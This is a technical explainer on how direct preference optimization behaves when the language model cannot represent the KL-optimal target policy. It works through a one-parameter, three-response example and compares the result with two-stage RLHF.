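# What direct preference optimization converges to when the target policy cannot be represented

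## What direct preference optimization aims at and what it assumes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response a person preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., NeurIPS 2023) introduced the method as a more direct way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In two-stage RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses, to the preference pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The second stage takes a lot of computation because the model must keep generating new responses for the reward model to score. DPO fits the language model directly to the pairs with a single loss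 function, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

The 2023 derivation shows that both methods produce the same trained model, assuming the language model can represent one particular probability distribution exactly. A model with a finite number of parameters may not be able to. In that case, the model DPO selects depends on where the derivation uses the assumption.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

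A language model defines a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model that preference training starts from and measures changes against. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on example answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other response $y_l$ (for "loser").

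DPO, like two-stage RLHF, assumes that a reward function $r(x,y)$ lies behind the labels. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula by assuming that a person perceives each reward with an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the higher perceived reward.

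The formula depends only on the difference in reward. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a small example to study a policy with too few parameters, and the rest of the argument here uses the same example. A single prompt has three possible responses, and responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 2 beats response 1 in 73% of comparisons, response 1 beats response 3 equally often, and response 2 beats response 3 in 88%.

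### The objective and its target policy

If reward were all that mattered, the best policy would always give response 2. Two-stage RLHF adds a penalty to prevent this kind of drift, since a learned reward model is unreliable far from the data and the reference policy has abilities worth keeping. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses is

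$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: $\text{KL}(p\|q)$ and $\text{KL}(q\|p)$ generally differ, and the distinction matters a great deal once the model cannot match its target. For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

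where the number $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy.

This objective has an exact solution, and a short rearrangement gives it. Writing the KL term as an expectation under $\pi$ and collecting everything inside one logarithm turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

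Because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, raising $J$ requires shrinking the divergence from $\pi^*$. The unique maximiser over all distributions is therefore $\pi^*$, the target policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sets out the mild conditions for this result: the policies and the reference must give positive probability to the same responses, and $Z(x)$ and the expectations must be finite.

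With $\beta = 1$, the target policy in the example multiplies the three equal starting probabilities by $e^2$, $e^3$ and $e^1$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Target policy | β log(target/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

An unrestricted policy thus reaches about (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), and its expected reward rises from 2 to about 2.58. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.27 leaves an objective value of 2.31. Always giving response 2 would raise the reward to 3, but the penalty would be $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so the objective value would be 1.90, lower than the reference policy's 2.

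### From the target policy to the DPO loss

Computing the target policy directly is hopeless for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by reading the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is still intractable, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels:

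$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The last column of the table differs from the rewards by a constant, $\log Z \approx 2.309$. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the gaps between responses are the same as the gaps between their rewards.

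Up to here every line is an identity about $\pi^*$. The final move replaces $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the policy that the language model produces with parameters $\theta$, and chooses $\theta$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

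The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. It equals $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the logarithm of the response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ is the step that requires the target policy to be representable, meaning that some setting of $\theta$ produces it exactly. When such a setting exists, it reproduces the true preference probabilities and minimises the loss. Otherwise, the loss still measures how well the policy fits the labels, but the derivation no longer connects the best fit to the KL-penalised objective.

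Later theorists identify the same assumption. Zeng and colleagues point out that the closed form for $\pi^*$ comes from optimising over the whole space of policies, and that the last step then drops the requirement that the trained policy have this form. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, name the realizability of the optimal policy, their word for representability, as the key assumption in DPO's design. Gopalan and colleagues describe it as the assumption of a "tabular" policy class. The policy class is the set of distributions that a model can produce as its parameters vary, and a tabular class contains every conditional distribution, as if each combination of prompt and response had its own adjustable entry in a table. Language models are far from tabular. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model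 builds text), there are about $10^{510}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so the parameters of any real network can reach only a small fraction of the possible distributions. This does not establish whether the particular target is one of the distributions the network can reach.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues also treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The theorem establishes that $\pi$ exists as a distribution, but a given network may have no parameters that produce it.

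Part of the correspondence holds however the model is restricted. For every $\theta$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ exactly maximises, over all distributions, the KL-penalised objective with its own implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r$. This follows from the same identity as before, and it is the sense in which Rafailov and colleagues call a language model "secretly a reward model" in their subtitle. DPO therefore always fits a reward, chosen from those that some policy in the class can express, and the true reward may not be among them.

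### What the loss constrains

The DPO loss depends on a policy only through differences of log-ratios. Multiplying $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ by the same factor leaves the loss on that pair unchanged, so the loss does not directly constrain how probable either response is.

Suppose the data in the example contain only comparisons between responses 1 and 2. The best fit requires response 2 to be $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as response 1. The target policy satisfies this, but so does (0.100, 0.272, 0.628), which gives most of its probability to the worst response and has an expected reward of only 1.64. The two policies have the same loss, even though the second makes both responses in the data less likely than they were at the start. If the comparisons link all three responses, only one policy fits best, because the differences between log-ratios and the requirement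 that probabilities sum to one then determine the whole policy.

Even the target policy lowers the probability of some responses that people usually prefer. Response 1 wins 73% of its comparisons with response 3, yet its probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245 because response 2 takes so much of the probability. A response gains probability under the target only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 2.31 here. Likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls while the loss also falls, can therefore occur when the loss is working correctly, though it can also have harmful causes.

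In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use this property to define "contextual preference accuracy", a measure of what DPO can achieve. It is how often a policy makes the preferred response more probable, relative to the other response, than the reference policy does. They show that reducing the DPO loss to the lowest value any predictor could reach also maximises this accuracy. They state that high accuracy does not establish that the model's responses have improved, and that the preferred response may remain less probable than the other.

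That last case arises if, for example, the reference policy is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which makes response 1 eight times as probable as the better response 2. With the same rewards and $\beta = 1$, the target policy is about (0.722, 0.245, 0.033), so response 1 is still about three times as probable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take cases like this as proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent only when the target policy ranks preferred responses first. They are right about the policies, but their conclusion does not follow. The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model holds whichever response the target policy makes more probable, and the KL-penalised objective has the same maximiser however one reaches it. Yang and colleagues themselves accept that RLHF also arrives at such a policy, as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty.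 Their complaint is better understood as a criticism of the objective, which lets a bad reference policy outweigh a modest difference in reward.

### Population optimum, finite samples and the path of training

"What DPO converges to" can mean three different things, and results about one of them need not hold for the others.

The population optimum is the policy that minimises the loss given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If response $y_1$ wins a comparison with true probability $p$ and a policy's implicit rewards predict probability $q$, the policy's average loss on that pair is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = p$. An unrestricted policy can match all three pairs in the example at once, so its population optimum is the target policy. The pair frequencies (how often each pair of responses occurs in the data) then make no difference, as long as the comparisons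 link all the responses. They matter when the policy cannot match every pair and must fit some less closely to fit others better. Even at a perfect fit, the loss stays above zero because the labels are random. With equal pair frequencies, its minimum in the example is about 0.51.

A finite-sample minimiser is a policy that minimises the loss on the collected data. If the only data are ten comparisons between responses 1 and 2, and response 2 wins eight of them, the best-fitting difference in implicit reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, although the true difference is 1. Such errors shrink as data accumulate. Shi and colleagues analyse the finite-data and unlimited-data regimes separately. They find that when both the true reward and the target policy are representable, DPO and two-stage RLHF attain the same value with unlimited data but can need very different amounts of data to get close to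 it.

The training path is the sequence of policies that an optimiser passes through. It begins at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, every predicted preference is 50% and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each step then follows the negative of the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\right].$$

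The last bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. The factor in front of it is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Because all responses share the same parameters, a step that improves one pair can also change the probabilities of responses outside that pair. No separate KL term constrains the policy during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution.

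### Four ways the derivation can fail

The argument from preference pairs to the target policy can break at four points:

- The policy class is too small, so that no parameter setting produces the target policy even though a reward function does generate the preferences.
- No reward function generates the preferences, as when three people with consistent but different rankings together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, a case that Zeng and colleagues construct.
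- The loss has no finite or unique optimum, either because one response wins every comparison in the data and a larger difference always fits better, or because the comparisons leave some probabilities undetermined.
- Training stops somewhere other than an optimum, so that the policy reflects the starting point, the optimiser and the stopping time as well as the loss.

The same symptom can have any of these causes, and the remedies differ. Wills and colleagues prove, for a standard family of neural networks, that greater capacity can remove the error from a limited model but does not change the error from inconsistent preferences, such as cycles. More labels for the same pairs do not enlarge the policy class. Gopalan and colleagues built their three-response example to isolate the effect of a small policy class. In it, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited,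 the reference policy covers every response, and the optimiser finds the true minimum.

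## The optimum as a projection onto the rewards a policy can express

Gopalan and colleagues prove that when the policy class cannot represent the target policy, the DPO loss is lowest for the policy in the class whose implicit reward predicts human preferences most accurately, on a weighted average over pairs of responses. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the choice of which responses to compare affects the trained policy even when the labels follow the true preferences exactly and the data are unlimited.

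### The projection theorem

A reward function assigns a number to every combination of prompt and response, so with $m$ combinations it is a point in $m$-dimensional space. Each parameter setting $\theta$ produces one implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, and together these rewards form a set $\mathcal{R}$ in that space. If the policy has $d$ parameters, $\mathcal{R}$ is a curve or surface of at most $d$ dimensions, which Gopalan and colleagues call the implicit reward manifold. For a language model, $\mathcal{R}$ leaves out almost every reward function.

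For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$, and let $q_\theta$ be the probability that the implicit reward predicts:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad q_\theta = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y')\big).$$

If the data contain this pair with frequency $n$, the population loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum n\,\big[-p\log q_\theta - (1-p)\log(1-q_\theta)\big],$$

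where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs. Adding and subtracting $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ splits each bracket into two parts:

$$-p\log q_\theta - (1-p)\log(1-q_\theta) = h(p) + d(p\,\|\,q_\theta).$$

Here $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the label. The other part,

$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

is the KL divergence between two distributions over the two possible labels. Only this part depends on $\theta$. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore the same as solving

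$$\min_{\hat r_\theta \in \mathcal{R}} \; \sum n\, d(p\,\|\,q_\theta),$$

which proves the theorem. The solution is a projection: it replaces a point outside the set $\mathcal{R}$ with the nearest point inside it, using the weighted sum as the measure of distance. The proof works for any $\beta$, any architecture and any optimiser that finds the minimum.

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every divergence in the sum can be zero at once. Otherwise, some must stay positive, and the frequencies determine how the optimum balances them.

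The distance is between predicted choices, so equal errors in reward can produce very different divergences. If two responses differ in reward by 1 and the policy's implicit rewards for them are equal, the divergence is 0.11. If they differ by 6 and the implicit rewards differ by 5, the divergence is only 0.0018, because either difference implies that people choose the better response more than 99% of the time. An error in a large reward difference can therefore add little to the loss.

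### White's result on misspecified maximum likelihood

The theorem is an instance of a much older result in statistics. DPO uses maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data, here the preference labels, as likely as possible. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what this method converges to when the true distribution lies outside the assumed family, a situation called misspecification. White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with independently raising the question earlier.

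The core of the answer takes one line, which Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives informally. Suppose the data come from a distribution $g$ and the model can produce only the distributions $f_\theta$. With more and more data, the average log-likelihood approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g] - \text{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

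The term $\mathbb{E}_g[\log g]$ does not involve $\theta$, so the most likely parameters minimise $\text{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$. If the minimiser is unique and some regularity conditions hold, the estimate converges to it.

DPO uses a conditional likelihood because it models the label given the pair but not which pairs people compare. Vuong extended White's analysis to conditional likelihoods in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Applying the same argument to DPO gives the sum over pairs in Gopalan and colleagues' theorem.

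White's result guarantees a well-defined limit, but this limit may not be what the analyst wanted to estimate. In preference training, the analyst wants the in-class optimum, which is the policy within the class that maximises true reward minus the KL penalty. When the target policy is not representable, White's argument does not imply that the best predictor of the labels is this optimum.

### Forward and reverse divergence

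Gopalan and colleagues call the projection in their theorem "reverse-KL" in both the paper and their conference slides, but their formula puts the true preference probabilities first and the model's second. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) sets out the more common convention, in which $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the forward divergence when $p$ is fixed and $q$ is the model being fitted. By that convention, DPO computes a forward projection of the preference probabilities, whereas a reverse projection would minimise the divergence with the model's distribution first.

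Gopalan and colleagues do not explain their wording, but it may come from information theory. *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy II* (2014) uses "reverse I-projection" for the distribution that maximum likelihood selects, which machine-learning researchers would call a forward projection.

A forward projection of preference probabilities does not guarantee that the trained policy will keep its responses diverse. When a model cannot match its target, forward projection typically spreads probability over everything the target makes likely, while reverse projection often concentrates on part of it. Neither tendency carries over directly to DPO's responses, because these descriptions usually concern distributions over the model's outputs, whereas the divergences in the theorem compare distributions over two labels.

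### The linear approximation and why it needs a large β

The set $\mathcal{R}$ is generally curved, which makes the projection hard to analyse. Gopalan and colleagues replace it with a flat surface that touches it at the reference policy. If $\theta_0$ denotes the reference policy's parameters, then for nearby $\theta$

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) \approx \beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

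The gradients on the right are fixed, so the approximate rewards form a linear space with at most $d$ dimensions. The policy class and the reference policy determine this space. Changing $\beta$ only changes which parameters correspond to each point in it.

The approximation error is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta L\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of the log-probabilities. A larger $\beta$ reduces this error, despite the factor of $\beta$ in the bound, because the parameters don't have to move as far. The size of the implicit reward is roughly proportional to $\beta\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|$, and the preference data determine how large that reward needs to be, so doubling $\beta$ halves the distance the parameters must move. The squared distance then falls to a quarter, and the error falls by half. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large $\beta$ keeps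 the error below any chosen tolerance. In the slides they describe this as stretching the manifold, much as a short arc looks straighter when the circle grows.

Whether $\beta$ is large depends on the scale of the rewards. At $\beta = 10$, a reward difference of 1 changes the relative probability of two responses by about 11%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it changes it by a factor of about 22,000. Parameters that produce such a change may be far from the region where the linear approximation is accurate, so conclusions that rest on the approximation are less secure. The projection theorem still holds.

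One family of policies needs no approximation. A log-linear policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)},$$

where $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the response. Its implicit reward is $\beta\,\theta\cdot\psi(x,y) - \beta\log Z_\theta(x)$. The second term cancels in comparisons, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in the derivation of the loss, and the remaining term is exactly linear in $\theta$. Shi and colleagues note that when the true reward is also linear in these features, a reward model built on them has the same optimal parameters as the policy.

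The cancellation depends on the policy choosing the whole response in one step. Shi and colleagues also study policies that are log-linear at each token, where each token's normalising constant depends on the tokens before it. These constants do not generally cancel between two responses that begin differently, so the implicit reward is no longer exactly linear. Language models generate text one token at a time, and their features also change during training.

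### The three-response example with one parameter

Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a conference talk, describes the policy in the three-response example as a language model with a single adjustable weight. The rewards are still 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is still uniform. The policy class is now

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}}.$$

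Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the reference policy. A positive $\theta$ makes response 1 more probable relative to response 3 and makes response 2 less probable relative to response 3 by the same factor. In every policy of this class, the product of the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 equals the square of the probability of response 3. In the target policy (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), the product is 0.163 and the square is 0.008, so the class does not contain the target.

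The class is log-linear, with features 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses. Every difference in implicit reward is therefore a multiple of a single number, $u = \beta\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues state their result for sufficiently large $\beta$, but in this class the calculation of $u$ is exact for every positive $\beta$. Each comparison, taken alone, has a value of $u$ that reproduces its true preference probability:

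| Comparison | True probability | Probability under the policy | Value of u that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 2 preferred to 1 | 0.731 | σ(−2u) | −0.5 |
| Response 1 preferred to 3 | 0.731 | σ(u) | 1 |
| Response 2 preferred to 3 | 0.881 | σ(−u) | −2 |

No single value satisfies all three. To find the best compromise, write $n_{12}$, $n_{13}$ and $n_{23}$ for the pair frequencies and set the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ to zero. The derivative of each pair's loss with respect to the predicted reward difference is the predicted probability minus the true one. The chain rule then multiplies the term for responses 1 and 2 by 2, because their implicit rewards differ by $2u$. After writing all the terms as functions that increase with $u$, the stationarity condition is

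$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2u)-\sigma(-1)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(u)-\sigma(1)\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(u)-\sigma(-2)\big] = 0.$$

Since the left side only rises as $u$ rises, it crosses zero once, so the optimum is unique.

With equal frequencies, the condition reduces to $\sigma(2u) + \sigma(u) \approx 0.694$, which gives $u \approx -0.43$. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy is (0.205, 0.481, 0.314), which makes the best response the most probable one and raises the expected reward from 2.0 under the reference policy to 2.17.

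Now suppose the data compare responses 1 and 3 ten times as often as each of the other pairs. The condition becomes

$$2\sigma(2u) + 11\sigma(u) \approx 7.968,$$

and its solution is $u \approx +0.40$. At $\beta = 1$, the policy is (0.472, 0.212, 0.316). The best response has fallen from 0.333 to 0.212, and the second-best has risen to 0.472. The expected reward is 1.90, so training has produced a policy worse than the one it started from.

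This is a preference reversal, because training has raised the probability of a worse response relative to that of a better one, as judged by the true preferences. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this goes further than likelihood displacement, because the better response not only loses probability but also falls relative to the worse one.

The extra comparisons were correct, since people do prefer response 1 to response 3, but this policy class can express that preference only by making response 2 less probable. Every policy in the class except the reference policy reverses at least one pair. A positive $u$ puts responses 1 and 3 ahead of response 2, and a negative $u$ puts response 3 ahead of response 1. The policy learned with equal frequencies has a negative $u$, so it improves expected reward despite reversing responses 1 and 3.

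The effect on expected reward does not depend on choosing $\beta = 1$. For any $\theta$, the expected reward is

$$2 + \frac{e^{-\theta}-1}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}},$$

which is below 2 whenever $\theta$ is positive. Changing $\beta$ changes the size of the loss in reward, but the tenfold imbalance lowers the reward at every $\beta$.

The example proves that DPO can make a policy worse because of a small policy class and the pair frequencies alone, even with unlimited clean data, exact optimisation and a reference policy that covers every response.

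The example is much weaker evidence about large language models. Gopalan and colleagues built the class so that improving one comparison would damage another. A model with billions of parameters may be flexible enough to avoid most such conflicts, although it also has vastly more responses to rank. The example shows that the failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires experiments on real models.

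### How far the pair frequencies can move the optimum

Different frequencies can put the optimum anywhere between $u = -2$ and $u = 1$. Below −2, the left side of the stationarity condition is negative whatever the frequencies, and above 1 it is positive, so no optimum can lie outside this range. To reach a chosen value inside it, drop the comparisons between responses 1 and 2 and set

$$\frac{n_{13}}{n_{23}} = \frac{\sigma(u)-\sigma(-2)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(u)}.$$

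This ratio takes every positive value as $u$ moves from −2 to 1. Reaching either endpoint requires data with only one kind of comparison. The table gives the optimum for several mixtures at $\beta = 1$.

| Frequency of pairs 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | u | Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 1 | −1.32 | (0.054, 0.746, 0.200) | 2.55 |
| 10, 1, 1 | −0.49 | (0.189, 0.503, 0.308) | 2.19 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 2.17 |
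| 1, 1, 3.65 | 0.00 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.40 | (0.472, 0.212, 0.316) | 1.90 |

An imbalance far smaller than tenfold is enough to cause harm. The optimum becomes positive when $n_{13}$ exceeds about $2n_{12} + 1.65n_{23}$. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once responses 1 and 3 appear together about 3.65 times as often as either other pair. At that threshold, the conflicting comparisons cancel and DPO leaves the policy where it started.

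The direction of the divergence has little effect on these results. Minimising the reverse divergence between preference probabilities would give $u = -0.50$ with equal frequencies and $u \approx 0.43$ with the tenfold imbalance, so the reversal would remain.

This kind of sensitivity also occurs in ordinary regression, and *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) uses it to define misspecification. A fitted quantity is well-specified if it does not depend on how often each input occurs. In DPO, the input is the pair of responses and the output is the label, so the pair frequencies are the distribution of inputs. By this definition, $u$ is misspecified in the example because it changes with the frequencies even though the preferences stay the same.

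Under this definition, two developers could use the same base model and collect labels from the same people, yet arrive at different policies because they compared different pairs. Collecting more labels for the same mixtures would not bring their results together. Buja and colleagues also show that when a model is misspecified, the random sampling of inputs adds to the variation that random labels already cause in finite-sample estimates. In DPO, two datasets drawn from the same source would therefore give somewhat different policies even if each pair came with its exact preference probability instead of a random label.

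Equal frequencies do not always help, because the effect also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy has $\theta_0 = 2$ in the same class, which gives probabilities of about (0.867, 0.016, 0.117), and let $u = \beta(\theta - \theta_0)$. Equal frequencies again give $u \approx -0.43$, but now the expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87 at $\beta = 1$. Response 2 is so rare that raising its relative probability adds little to the expected reward, and shifting probability from response 1 to response 3 lowers it by more.

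If the pairs were sampled from the reference policy, responses 1 and 3 would be compared about 7.4 times as often as responses 1 and 2. The optimum would then be $u \approx +0.43$, and the expected reward would rise to 1.93. With the uniform reference policy, nearly the same $u$ lowered the expected reward.

Gopalan argues in the talk that we generally can't predict whether the outcome will be good or bad. Developers often choose which responses to send for labeling, so the paper somewhat overstates the problem when it calls the relative frequencies "beyond the learner's control". But developers lack the information to choose well, because the frequencies that help depend on the true rewards, which the labels are supposed to reveal. Gopalan and colleagues therefore change the loss instead, adding auxiliary variables to it in a method called AuxDPO.

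It is hard to tell from the loss how poor the policy is. With equal frequencies, the minimum loss is 0.65 in the restricted class and 0.51 for an unrestricted policy, a gap of 0.14. With the tenfold imbalance, the minimums are 0.67 and 0.56, so the gap is only 0.10 even though the policy is worse. If the data contain only comparisons between responses 1 and 3, the gap disappears because the policy predicts those preferences perfectly at $u = 1$, where its expected reward is 1.85.

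*Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes the same effect in linear regression, where a wrong model can look correct if the data cover only a narrow range of inputs. Testing on held-out comparisons does not reveal the problem if they have the same mixture of pairs as the training data. With the tenfold imbalance, the harmful policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one in 64% of held-out comparisons. Any policy with a negative $u$, including the one that equal frequencies produce, does so in only 36%.

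## How the result differs from two-stage reinforcement learning

In the running example with $\beta = 1$, two-stage RLHF converges to about $\theta = -1.0$, with an expected reward of 2.42, regardless of which pairs people compared. DPO converges to $\theta = -0.43$ or $\theta = +0.40$, depending on the mixture of pairs. Both methods train the same one-parameter policy, but RLHF first learns the true reward with a separate model that can represent it. The limits of the policy class therefore matter only in RLHF's second stage.

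### RLHF with the true reward computes a reverse projection

The identity behind the target policy,

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

holds for every policy, including those in a restricted class. Maximising $J$ over the class is therefore the same as minimising $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ over it. The in-class optimum is the reverse projection of the target policy, and RLHF finds it if its reward model is exact and reinforcement learning reaches the global maximum.

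The table compares this optimum with DPO's results in the running example. It also includes the forward projection, which minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, responses 1 and 3 compared ten times as often | 0.40 | (0.472, 0.212, 0.316) | 1.90 | 1.84 |
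| DPO, equal frequencies | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Forward projection | −0.68 | (0.146, 0.566, 0.288) | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| Reverse projection (RLHF) | −1.00 | (0.091, 0.664, 0.245) | 2.42 | 2.15 |

RLHF gives the best response almost exactly its target probability of 0.665, but it roughly swaps the probabilities of the other two. Response 3 ends up more probable than response 1, so RLHF also causes a preference reversal. The reference policy is the only policy in this class that avoids one.

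As Gopalan and colleagues point out, RLHF does guarantee that expected reward will not fall below the reference policy's. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its $J$ equals its expected reward. It also belongs to the class, so the in-class optimum has at least as high a $J$. The optimum's expected reward is at least as high as its own $J$, because $J$ subtracts a nonnegative KL penalty from expected reward.

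DPO can reach a higher expected reward than RLHF. When the data contained ten times as many comparisons between responses 2 and 3, it reached 2.55. But that policy has a KL penalty of 0.40, so its $J$ is 2.14, slightly below RLHF's 2.15. DPO can also reach the in-class optimum if the pair frequencies happen to be right. One such mixture has about three times as many comparisons between responses 2 and 3 as between responses 1 and 3, and none between 1 and 2.

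The gradients show where the two methods part. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, write $\Delta r$ for the difference in true reward and $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ for the difference in implicit reward. Shi and colleagues derive

$$\nabla J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r_\theta)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')}\right],$$

whereas the DPO loss has the gradient

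$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\text{data}}\left[\big(\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')}\right].$$

Both methods push the policy toward the true differences in reward. RLHF measures the error in units of reward, on pairs that the current policy generates, whereas DPO measures it in preference probabilities, on pairs from a fixed dataset.

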